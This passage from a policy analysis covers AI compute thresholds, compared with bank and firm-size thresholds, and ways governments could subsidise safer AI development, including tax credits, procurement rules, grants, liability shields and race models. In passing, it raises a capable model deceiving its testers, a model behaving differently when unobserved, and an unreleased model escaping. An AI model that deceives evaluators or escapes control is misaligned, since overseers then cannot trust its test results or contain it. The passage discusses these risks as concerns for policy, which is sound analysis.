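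The Cleveland Fed also cites an estimate that the 2010 law cost a bank with just over $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year, of which only about $1 million came from the duties that began at that size. If such a bank's annual profit were 1% of its assets, the $1 million would be 0.2% of that profit. As in France, a small cost was enough to produce a visible cluster just below the threshold. S&P Global reported that New York Community Bancorp avoided crossing the threshold for years. An opinion article in The Hill pointed out that at the end of 2016 two banks had $49 billion in assets and the next bank above them had $63 billion.

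Other banks moved well past a threshold by buying a competitor, which spread the new costs over a larger business. The 2010 law also had a lower threshold, at $10 billion. *Bright Lines* (2018) found that banks approaching it were more likely to make acquisitions than similar banks before the law, and chose bigger targets. But fewer banks crossed it overall: among those with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets, the share that moved above $10 billion and stayed there for a year fell from about 15% to 7%, according to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the law's thresholds grew more slowly and charged businesses more for loans.

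The greater danger is that a bank becomes risky before it becomes large. Silicon Valley Bank grew very quickly and collapsed in March 2023. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said many of its risks had built up while it had less than $100 billion in assets. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that he wanted supervision of fast-growing banks to increase "on a gradual slope and not a cliff".

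### What this means for a compute threshold

These studies suggest that some AI developers would stay just below a compute threshold, and that they would lose less by doing so than a French firm loses by turning away workers. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could escape California's law by using slightly less than 10^26. The difference is about three weeks of growth, since the compute behind the largest models grows fivefold a year. A leading developer that wanted to use 10^27 would have to give up nine tenths of its compute, so it would probably accept the law's duties instead. The developers just below the threshold would therefore mostly be those behind the leaders.

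Those followers could be the developers that a regulator most wants to examine. French firms just below 50 employees are unusually productive for their size, because some of them would otherwise have grown past that size. Similarly, a developer that limited its compute to avoid a law would try to make its model as capable as possible by other means, such as better algorithms or distillation. French firms got only about 3.6% more hours from each worker. But algorithmic progress gives developers several times as much capability per unit of compute every year, and compute is also harder to count than employees.

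Inflation pushes ordinary banks over a fixed dollar threshold, so over time the rules cover more of them than Congress intended. In June 2026, two banking associations asked regulators to raise the thresholds and then adjust them automatically (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because as algorithms improve, models can reach the same dangerous abilities with less compute. The threshold therefore has to fall to keep covering them.

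Lawmakers will probably face more pressure to raise a compute threshold than to lower it. Developers near the threshold would save money if it rose, while the people whom a small but dangerous model might harm don't know who they are and have no trade association to lobby for them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* warns that once Congress draws a line, firms lobby to move, preserve or evade it. The FRONTIER Act would make the upward pressure worse because officials could raise its compute threshold but not lower it. Reductions would be harder to lobby against if the law scheduled them in advance. But a former Treasury official told Advisor Perspectives that a moving threshold would make bank mergers harder to plan. A moving compute threshold would do the same to long training runs.

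Barr's gradual slope would suit AI developers that grow quickly, such as Cedar, the laboratory whose low revenue exempts it from most of the duties in the state laws. Bank regulators expect banks to prepare for stricter standards long before they cross a threshold, and Huntington Bancshares began preparing for the $250 billion threshold in 2022. An AI law could likewise require a developer to register at 10^25 FLOP, protect its weights from theft at a slightly higher level, and have its safety tests ready before it starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Registration costs so little that few developers would shrink a training run to avoid it, and the regulator would learn about Cedar before Cedar had a dangerous model to sell.

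## How could governments pay for safer AI development?

Registering at 10^25 FLOP would cost Cedar almost nothing, but a $20 million testing programme would take two thirds of everything it has earned in its three years. A government that wants Cedar to run the tests could help by offering money, computing time, government contracts or protection from lawsuits. Different people would bear the cost of each.

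| Support | Who bears the cost | What earns it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for developers | Taxpayers | Spending more on safety research and publishing the findings | US proposals |
| Tax credit for customers | Taxpayers | Buying a certified AI service | US proposal |
| Government purchasing | Agencies, which have fewer models to choose from | A recognised safety evaluation | US proposals |
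| Grants and computing time | Taxpayers and private funders | A winning research proposal | In use in Britain, proposed for American assessors |
| Protection from lawsuits | People harmed when someone misuses an AI model | Certified outside oversight | California has enacted the oversight without the protection |

### A 25% tax credit

A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill, so taxpayers cover part of whatever earns the credit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. A developer would have to meet three conditions:

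- spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before
- publish the findings, leaving out details that would create a security risk
- maintain a public safety policy that covers how it assesses risks and responds to incidents

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. In March 2025, the group began pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget bill, Axios reported. Congress passed the bill in July without the credit.

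Suppose Alder raises its safety research from $100 million to $140 million. It gets $10 million if the credit applies only to the increase, and $35 million if the credit applies to the full $140 million. The proposal supports both readings. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel says the aim is to reward new investment instead of subsidising what companies already do, which points to $10 million. But Haykel's example applies the 25% credit to all $40 million of a hypothetical company's qualifying research, regardless of what it spent the year before. That points to $35 million, and on this reading the previous year's spending only determines who is eligible.

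Haykel also treats the result as tax-exempt income, which is worth much less than a credit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, exempting $10 million of income saves a company $2.1 million. Alder's reward could range from $2.1 million to $35 million, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

The two readings of the credit also give Alder different reasons to spend:

| Alder raises its spending from $100 million to | Credit on the increase only | Credit on all spending |
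|---|---|---|
| $101 million | $0.25 million | $25.25 million |
| $140 million | $10 million | $35 million |

If the credit covers all spending, Alder receives $25.25 million for its first extra $1 million of research. After that, both versions pay 25 cents per extra dollar, so the broader credit costs taxpayers $25 million more without giving Alder any further reason to expand its research.

The narrower version would pay Alder nothing in the second year if it kept spending $140 million a year, because its spending would not have risen. Over ten years, Alder would do $400 million of extra research and receive a single payment of $10 million. Under the broader version, it could raise its spending slightly each year and collect at least $35 million every time. Fixing the baseline at $100 million for several years, and paying only for spending above it, would avoid both problems.

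Neither version of the credit does much about the race. When Alder tests alone, it pays $20 million for the tests and loses $300 million in sales. A 25% credit would return at most $5 million, and only if testing counted as research. A credit is better suited to research that might eventually make the tests faster.

### Credits for customers, and taking the money back

In *Racing to Safety*, the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a wider scheme that combines a research credit, incentives for customers and a way to take benefits back from unsafe developers. They write that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety, and that tax incentives could make safety research profitable without penalising other research.

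In a review of an earlier draft, Narotzki writes that the research credit would cover work such as alignment research, tests of how well a model resists attack, and interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. Customers would get a credit for buying products that met standards from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A customer credit would affect competition directly. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a 10% credit on each token that a business buys from a certified provider. Suppose only Alder tests its model and gets certified. It can sell for four of the six months, and customers spend $1.2 billion in those four months. Allowing for the $50 million it saves in expected accident losses, testing pays if Alder wins more than 72.5% of that spending, or $870 million. At that share, the credit would cost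 taxpayers $87 million, much less than the $270 million needed to pay Alder directly.

Whether a 10% discount would attract that many customers depends on how similar the two models are. If both companies got certified, the discount would favour neither, and taxpayers would pay $180 million every six months for tests that cost $40 million. The government could reduce the credit once most providers had qualified, but the customers receiving it would object.

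Arbel points out that customer credits can also influence foreign companies, as when American energy-efficiency credits led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. A research credit can't influence a developer that pays no American tax. But Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer who chose it for its price would probably not switch to Claude for a 10% credit.

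Under the earlier draft, a developer whose AI caused a serious safety failure would have to repay its tax benefits and might also owe a surcharge. The money would fund independent safety research. Repayment could deter moderate failures, but owing $35 million in old credits would add little deterrence for a company already facing $50 billion in damages. The penalty might also give developers a reason to describe serious failures as minor. If the penalties prevented failures, they would raise little money, so researchers would need another source of funding.

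### The government as a customer

Arbel calls policies that reward safety instead of punishing its absence "catalytic regulation". They include tax credits, government purchasing and public honours. One argument for them is that few American lawmakers want to be seen slowing companies that compete with China. Another is that nobody yet knows which safety methods a law should require. Rewards can fund the search for effective methods, and lawmakers or courts can later adopt the successful ones as standards.

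The second argument is the more durable one. The political mood can change, as the bipartisan FRONTIER Act showed three months after Arbel wrote.

Under Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter", companies that led on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. But simpler compliance could remove checks that helped make these companies safe.

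OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint instead suggests barring federal agencies from using frontier AI on their own systems unless it has undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Agencies also could not buy products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover the whole system, including its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't specify what result a model would need.

Suppose the federal government makes up 5% of the market, so Birch can earn $7.5 million a month from it. Under a purchasing ban, Birch could release its model to everyone else immediately, test it for two months and then start selling to the government. It would earn $30 million from federal sales over the remaining four months, enough to justify $20 million of tests. The ban would get Birch's model tested, but Birch would keep almost all of its head start over Alder.

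Other public buyers could increase the pressure. Citizen Portal reports that a witness at an Ohio hearing on voluntary verification expected schools and health-care purchasers to adopt it early, because they may prefer suppliers with a verification mark.

But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's purchasing ban, audits and risk evaluations all rely on methods that do not yet exist. Unless the government developed those methods first, the ban would either block every frontier model or let models through on a superficial test.

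Honours are the cheapest reward Arbel proposes. A presidential medal would go to about three organisations a year, on condition that they published some of their safety methods, and a public leaderboard would track who solved safety problems first. Arbel thinks prestige would be harder for companies to fake than a tax claim. That may be true of a medal that experts award, but a leaderboard is easier to exploit because developers can train their models for any test whose questions they can predict.

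### Grants and computing time

Governments can give grants for safety research outside the companies that build frontier models. The best-documented example is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had £27 million available by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, other governments and private funders also contributed.

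Researchers can apply for up to £1 million each. The AI Security Institute reported that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The project awarded 60 grants. An earlier British programme, described in the Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how to protect infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

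The Alignment Project also offers up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits, DIGIT reported when the project launched. Many safety experiments need more chips than a university can afford. At $2 per chip-hour, £5 million buys roughly 3.3 million chip-hours, about a twentieth of what a training run at California's threshold takes. That is enough for many experiments on existing models but not to build a frontier model. Computing time is also harder to divert than cash, because the provider can see roughly how a researcher uses it.

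Grants for published research don't give any one developer an advantage. If a university finds a faster way to test models, Alder and Birch can both use it. But neither company has to adopt the method, and outside researchers may not have access to the newest models.

OpenAI wants the United States to fund the assessors too. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, could give grants to new assessment organisations, universities and technical institutes that develop evaluations and audits. The grants could produce some of the methods that the Institute for Security and Technology says are missing, if Congress funded the work several years before agencies had to rely on it. OpenAI would also benefit from a wider choice of assessors, so the grants should come with rules about whose money an assessor may accept.

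### Protection from lawsuits

A government can also reward a developer by limiting who may sue it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the following exchange:

1. A government commission licenses private organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
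3. While the developer is certified, nobody can sue it for negligence or similar wrongs because a customer misused its model.
4. The developer loses this protection if the organisation withdraws the certificate, or if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

Many developers might choose the most lenient auditor. To prevent this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke an auditor's licence, which would remove the protection from all of its clients. If Alder and Birch shared an auditor, and Birch's model caused a disaster after a careless audit, Alder could lose its protection too. Alder therefore has a reason to avoid lenient auditors, but the commission may hesitate to revoke the licence of an auditor that most of the industry uses.

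Ball compares frontier AI to the telephone network. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company for it. People can misuse a general-purpose AI in so many ways that a court might call almost any harm foreseeable. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if someone else was more to blame. The protection would not cover a developer's own use of AI, so a developer would still be liable if its unreleased model escaped and did damage.

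The cost of this subsidy does not appear in a government budget. People harmed by misuse would pay for it, because they could no longer recover their losses from the developer, and the customer who misused the model may not have the money to compensate them.

Alder might not value the protection much. Its expected loss from an accident was $50 million, less than a sixth of the $320 million cost of testing alone. If the tests find the fault and Alder fixes it, Alder no longer needs protection from that accident. The offer is mainly valuable to a developer that fears unpredictable juries or risks its auditor will miss.

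Ball also describes weaker versions. One limits the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage, so developers would still risk their own money in the worst disasters. In another, a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption").

California considered the second version and dropped it. An early draft of SB 813 gave certified models a rebuttable presumption, according to BillTrack50. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) records the industry group TechNet's complaint that a later draft "lacks clear incentives". Governor Newsom signed the final law on 9 September 2026. It gives the state until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verification organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to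 use these organisations. If someone sues a developer, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit may therefore help in court, but much less than Ball's protection would.

Other states have been similarly cautious. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. An Ohio draft includes the rebuttable presumption. The FRONTIER Act would also use competing verification organisations, but it would require the largest developers to hire one whether or not they got anything in return.

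An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered developers much more protection while requiring much less of them. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that a developer would not be liable for catastrophic harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low standard and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill without the liability shield. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) does not list SB 3444 among the laws enacted by 3 August. OpenAI, which had backed the bill, wrote in June that liability laws should not provide "blanket safe harbors".

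The Illinois bill would have given large developers a valuable protection in return for documents much like those that California already made them publish.

### Would the developer have done the work anyway?

Additionality, the research that happens only because of a subsidy, is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the subsidy. Suppose Alder would have raised its safety research from $100 million to $130 million without a credit, and a 25% credit persuades it to spend $140 million. Only $10 million of the research is additional. If the credit applies only to the $40 million increase, it costs taxpayers $10 million and a quarter of the subsidised research is additional. If it applies to all $140 million, it costs $35 million and 7% is additional.

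Requiring a company to spend more on safety research than it did the previous year is a weak test in a fast-growing industry. If Alder's total research budget doubled from $2 billion to $4 billion while its safety research rose from $100 million to $140 million, it would still qualify for the credit, even though safety's share of the budget fell from 5% to 3.5%. Congress could require safety's share to rise instead, though a company might then relabel some of its other research as safety research.

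A subsidy also leads to less additional safety work when a law already requires that work. Developers covered by the state laws must publish a safety framework whether or not they want a tax credit, so making a public safety policy a condition of the credit adds little for them. If SB 27 set a minimum share of compute for reducing risk, a credit should pay only for work above that minimum, unless its purpose is to help a small company afford the required work.

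The extra research that a subsidy produces is easier to measure for grants than for tax credits. The Alignment Project invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. Its managers could track how many of the other 41 applicants went ahead with other money. If most did, the grants added less research than they paid for.

### What counts as safety research?

A credit gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let eight kinds of research qualify, including data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration". Collaboration research could include making a chatbot easier to work with, which any developer would do anyway to attract customers.

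Arbel replies that AI companies already have plenty of money and motivation for capability research, so it would make no sense for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy into it. This is a good reply to the fear that the credit would pay for more powerful models, but companies could also relabel research they already do. If its baseline allows, a company could call $100 million of that research safety work and claim $25 million. Taxpayers would lose as much as if it had diverted the subsidy.

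Some research improves both safety and capability, so funding for research honestly labelled as safety work can also advance capability. For example, training models on human feedback made them less likely to give harmful answers and much more useful to customers. Arbel notes that results on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

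Work of this kind can be worth doing, but customers already give companies a reason to do it. A subsidy would add more if it focused on work that rarely helps sell a product, such as checking whether a model can help with biological weapons or whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. A shorter list of qualifying work would be easier to enforce, though it could miss new kinds of safety research.

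Publishing subsidized safety research helps outsiders judge what the subsidy bought and lets other developers use the results. It also makes the research less attractive to the company that paid for it, because rivals get the results free. Arbel suggests patenting safety methods and requiring the patent holders to license them to everyone for a modest fee. The inventor would earn something, but even a modest fee would discourage some developers from using the method, and the public wants as many as possible to use it.

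### Paying for results

The IRS can check whether a company spent $140 million, but it is much less able to judge whether the research made AI safer. Narotzki lists the agency's lack of technical expertise among the scheme's main problems. Haykel would let the IRS consult NIST and the Federal Trade Commission. They could help define qualifying research, but a well-documented project may still not make any model safer.

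Governments could avoid subsidising useless work by paying for results. For instance, a government could offer a prize for a test that reliably detects hidden abilities in AI models, and let independent researchers try to fool the test before paying. This only works when someone can recognise a solution. There is no agreed measure of how much a developer has reduced the risk of losing control of its AI, so a payment based on that would probably reward developers for scoring well on the chosen measure, whether or not they had reduced the risk.

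Certification schemes have the same difficulty, and their reliability also depends on who pays the certifier. California's SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a certifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

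### Subsidising rich companies

Frontier developers can afford to do more safety research than they do. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, but according to Arbel the team got only 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Arbel argues that a tax credit would change how developers divide their money. Arbel notes that drug companies were also rich when Congress created a tax credit for research on rare diseases, and that the credit helped to redirect some of their research.

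That example supports Arbel's view that money was not the main obstacle. It also suggests that a 25% discount might not have been enough. If a research director thinks a group of chips will earn twice as much improving the next model as doing safety work, a 25% discount on the safety work won't change the decision.

A tax credit can also favour the companies that need it least. A developer can use an ordinary credit only if it owes tax, so a large, profitable company would benefit immediately, while Cedar would get nothing until it made a profit. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, which means the government pays the company in cash, or letting companies sell their credits. Either would help Cedar, but refunds also attract fraudulent claims from companies that do little real research.

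A limit per company would keep most of the money from going to the largest developers. For example, the government could refund half the cost of required safety tests, up to $10 million a year. Alder and Cedar would each get $10 million towards a $20 million programme. If Alder had revenue of $10 billion, the refund would equal 0.1% of that revenue, compared with a third of everything Cedar has earned so far. The refund would lead to little extra testing at Alder, which would have to test anyway, but lawmakers would find it easier to remove the revenue gate and require the same tests from Cedar.

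## When do subsidies make AI safer, and when do they backfire?

Cedar's $10 million refund would pay only for safety tests. Cheap computing power is less restricted, because a developer can use the same chips to test a model or to make it more capable. Economic models suggest that this difference matters a great deal, and that some well-meant subsidies would make a disaster more likely.

### What happens when compute gets cheaper

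Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that race to develop a powerful AI. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Two equations describe what it gets:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the firm's AI and s is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 mean a 90% chance that it does not. A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute.

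The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety, while if θ = 0, performance does not affect them. θ could be negative for a product like a self-driving car, which few people would buy if it crashed often.

A firm's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a fixed prize, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every firm suffers a loss. In the main version of the model, any firm can cause the disaster. In another version, only the winner can.

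To see what cheaper compute does, put the first equation into the second:

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ)

If a firm multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by c > 1, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by c^α, and the extra performance compute divides them by c^(θβ). The odds of safety therefore fall when θ > α/β.

Suppose that α = β = 0.5, so a firm needs four times as much compute to double its performance. The dividing line is then θ = 1:

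| | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| α − θβ | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| A 10% risk of causing a disaster becomes | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Safety compute needed to stay equally safe when performance compute doubles | 2.8 times as much | 1.4 times as much |

Real firms would not just double both. When θ is 1.5 and compute gets cheaper, a firm sees the danger growing and moves some of its compute towards safety. But Jensen and colleagues find that identical firms never move enough to cancel the effect. Cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely when θ > α/β and less likely when θ < α/β.

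Conversely, a tax on compute makes AI safer if θ is high. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, describes this as another way of putting the argument for slowing AI down.

Nobody knows the value of θ for the most dangerous AI. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which suggests that θ is low. But that research measured whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, and stopping a very capable model from deceiving its testers could get much harder as the model improves. A government that gave every developer cheap compute would be assuming that this won't happen.

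### Backing one developer

A government could instead subsidize a single firm. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the risk of disaster as small as the government likes, but a smaller one can raise the risk.

An example with Alder and Birch shows how large "large enough" can be. Let θ = 1.5 and α = β = 0.5, and suppose a disaster costs each firm as much as the prize is worth. At the full price of compute, each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one of them does is 9.8%. (The other values are invented too: A = 12.84, B = 1 and a compute price of 1, with the prize also worth 1.) Solving the model's equations gives:

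| Subsidy | Risk of disaster | Alder's chance of winning the race | Cost to the government, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 50% | 0 |
| Half-price compute for both firms | 10.5% | 50% | 19% |
| Half-price compute for Alder | 10.0% | 57% | 9% |
| 90% off compute for Alder | 9.6% | 72% | 65% |
| 99% off compute for Alder | 7.5% | 85% | 420% |
| Half-price safety compute for both firms | 8.3% | 50% | 6% |

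When Alder pays half price, it buys more compute for both purposes, and its AI becomes more dangerous because θ is high. Birch's AI becomes slightly more dangerous too. Birch is now less likely to win, so it has less to lose from a disaster and spends less on avoiding one.

As the discount grows, Birch falls so far behind that Alder has little to gain from more performance. Alder can then use its nearly free compute for safety. But even a 90% discount barely improves on no subsidy, and the 99% discount costs the government over four times what the prize is worth.

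The subsidy in the last row is far better value. It costs less than giving Alder alone half-price compute, and it lowers the risk, whereas Alder's discount raises it. This is because it lowers the price only of compute that a firm uses for safety. Better safety methods would help even more. If research doubled A for both firms, the risk would fall to 7.0%. It would fall further, to 5.1%, if the firms did not respond by moving some compute from safety to performance.

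The numbers depend on the values chosen, and a real government would find it hard to separate safety compute from the rest. Still, the comparison supports the summary's main advice that changing the price of compute does not look especially promising by itself, and that a discount for firms that pass a safety audit is "probably much better".

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with algebra alone, so they had a computer find the best strategies for many combinations of values and checked that each claim held. The claims are therefore regularities that have not been proved, and any of them could fail for an untested combination.

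### Why helping the careful firm can go wrong

When one firm is only slightly more careful than its rivals, subsidizing it often does no more good than subsidizing one of them.

Suppose Alder fears a disaster somewhat more than Birch does. If the government subsidises Alder's compute, Birch falls behind and cuts corners on safety to catch up. Alder was already fairly safe, so its own improvement may not offset the added danger from Birch. If Birch gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure and can afford more safety, while Alder, now behind, is reluctant to cut corners. In one example, where one firm's estimate of its own losses from a disaster is twice the other's, subsidising the less worried firm gives the safer outcome at every value of θ that Jensen and colleagues plot.

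When the gap between the firms is very wide, the government should help Alder, as intuition suggests. If Birch believes that safety takes almost no effort, it will spend little on safety however cheap compute gets. But this holds reliably only in the version where the winner alone can cause a disaster.

A subsidy should depend on what a company does, such as passing a test, and not on its reputation. The model does not justify paying careless firms, because it assumes that each firm's attitude to risk is fixed. Real companies would soon learn that looking careless brings in money.

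The same reasoning applies to a firm that is behind for technical reasons. Jensen and colleagues consider a leader that gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute. When θ is moderately high, halving the leader's price is better than helping the laggard, because the latter makes the race closer. When θ is higher still, subsidising neither is best. When θ is low, helping the laggard can be better.

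A general computing grant that helps a laboratory like Cedar catch up with Alder gives both laboratories more reason to hurry. Paying for Cedar's safety tests carries much less of this risk, although Cedar can still buy chips with the money it would have spent on tests.

### Would a monopoly be safer?

The largest subsidies work by making everyone else unable to compete. The summary gives the conclusion in a heading, "Monopolies good for safety, competition encourages risk-taking." In Gan's race model, the risk of catastrophe also rises with competition, from 53% with two racing developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

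This is a poor argument for creating a monopoly. Jensen and colleagues assume that the prize is the same size however good the winner's AI is, and acknowledge that their result does not strictly hold if firms value performance for its own sake. A real monopolist could earn more from a better model, so it would still have a reason to hurry, and it would have no careful competitor to embarrass it. The monopoly would also have to be worldwide, because an American subsidy that drove Birch out of business would leave Moonshot in the race.

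The models also leave out the ordinary harms of monopoly. Customers would pay more, and a government that had spent tens of billions of dollars on a national champion might hesitate to punish it. If the champion's safety methods were flawed, no other developer would be using different ones. Safety policy would also be protecting the largest firms, as some critics already suspect it does.

A common rule can reduce the pressure to race while leaving several companies in business. Governments should try such a rule before paying one company to defeat the others.

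### Rewards and penalties between developers

A subsidy rewards companies for being careful. A government could also punish carelessness, and Han and colleagues compare the two approaches in their model of a race between SAFE and UNSAFE companies. They add careful companies that respond to what a rival did in the previous round. Some slow down a rival that was careless, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Others speed up a rival that was careful, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response also slows the company that makes it.

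Penalties usually work better than subsidies in the range of risks where competition traps companies into carelessness (33% to 78% when careless work is 1.5 times as fast). A penalty can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it stops both companies completely, careful companies prevail throughout the range.

A reward has to speed up the company that receives it by more than it slows the company that gives it. Suppose giving a reward slows a company by 1.5 units, but receiving one speeds it up by 3. Two companies that reward each other then move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 times the normal careful speed. They do better than careless companies once the risk exceeds 1 − 2.5/(3 × 1.5), or about 44%, compared with 78% for careful companies that give no rewards.

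Companies that reward careful ones seldom last, because a careful company can accept the help without giving any back. But these rewarders can displace careless companies before careful companies that give no help displace them, so they help caution spread.

The case for rewards is strongest when the danger is small. When the risk is below 33%, strong penalties can suppress useful innovation, while rewards leave the companies' behaviour almost unchanged. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that penalties may be better when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Uncertainty is a weaker reason to prefer rewards for frontier AI, because their model leaves out harm to outsiders.

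These rewards also differ from government payments because they come from other developers and work by making the recipient faster. Government cash would have the same effect only if the recipient used it to speed up. In Gan's model, speed itself is the danger, so a subsidy that copied Han and colleagues' rewards too closely could help the careful company win but make the whole race more dangerous.

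### Audits, fines and subsidies for everyday errors

A subsidy is more promising in Tsoy's supply chain of one AI provider and several travel agencies, because the agencies already lose money when their chatbots make mistakes. Tsoy compares three ways to get more safety work out of such a market:

| Policy | Effect on safety work | Effect on profits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety | Rises if the minimum is high enough to matter | Can fall | A very strict minimum may drive the provider out or stop agencies from using AI |
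| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | May slow the adoption of AI |
| Subsidies for safety work | Rises if the right companies receive them | Rise | Cost public money |

Who receives the subsidy matters because the agencies top up whatever protection the provider supplies. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of protection and the provider supplies 60, so the agency adds 40. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 80, the agency adds only 20, and the total is still 100. The subsidy saves the agencies some money but makes nobody safer. A subsidy to the agencies would increase safety because it lowers the price of the last units of protection. If the agencies do no safety work of their own, the subsidy should go to the provider instead.

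Subsidising the provider can still save resources, because one improvement to its model helps every agency. Tsoy finds that the agencies may want more of these improvements than the provider does, but have no way to pay for them together. A government could tax the companies in the market to fund part of a subsidy to the provider.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Fines also work less well against these harms, because a regulator must first find out who caused them. That strengthens the argument for audits or subsidies, which can apply before anything goes wrong. None of these results carries over easily to catastrophes, which Tsoy's model leaves out.

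### When paying polluters increases pollution

Environmental economists have argued about similar subsidies for decades. Paying a factory to pollute less seems equivalent to taxing its pollution. In an example from *Environmental Economics* (Cropper and Oates, 1992), the government pays a factory 10 cents for each pound of sulphur it avoids emitting. Each pound the factory does emit then costs it 10 cents in lost payments, the same as under a 10-cent tax.

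But the tax lowers the industry's profits, while the subsidy raises them and so, over time, attracts new factories and keeps old ones open. William Baumol and Wallace Oates showed that total pollution can rise as a result, even though each factory pollutes less.

Suppose ten factories emit 100 tons each, or 1,000 tons in total. Each cuts its emissions to 80 tons in return for a subsidy, but the payments attract four more factories. The fourteen factories now emit 1,120 tons. Under a tax, the original ten might also cut to 80 tons each, but one might close, leaving a total of 720 tons.

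Subsidies for cutting pollution do not always increase the total. Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains that the increase appears most clearly when a factory can pollute less only by producing less. The subsidy then draws in new firms, the product's price falls, and customers buy more of it. Total pollution can fall if factories have cleaner ways to produce the same goods, or if growth in the industry drives up the cost of something scarce, such as skilled managers.

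Both exceptions apply to AI to some extent. Developers can make a model safer without making fewer models, and a shortage of chips and researchers limits how many companies can enter. Whether a subsidy backfires also depends on how much it reduces each developer's risk. If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a subsidy cuts that chance by a quarter, one extra developer cancels the whole benefit. If the subsidy cuts it in half, it would take three extra developers to cancel the benefit. At the frontier, a subsidy is probably more likely to keep a struggling developer from dropping out than to create several new ones.

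Governments can try to prevent the problem by paying only existing firms. Cropper and Oates describe a version in which a firm keeps its right to the payments even if it leaves the industry, so the money gives it no reason to stay. In AI, this would mean paying current developers but not new ones, which would be hard to defend against the charge of regulatory capture. It could also mean paying a company for years after it stopped building AI.

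A charge on the industry looks more practical. Fullerton and Mohr (2002), in *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax*, study subsidies for cleaner methods when pollution is hard to observe. For example, subsidising legal disposal of toxic waste leads some firms to stop dumping it illegally, but it also lowers firms' disposal costs, so they produce more. A tax on the firms' products removes this side effect and helps pay for the subsidy. Fullerton and Mohr calculate that the combination is worth more than three times as much to society as the subsidy alone.

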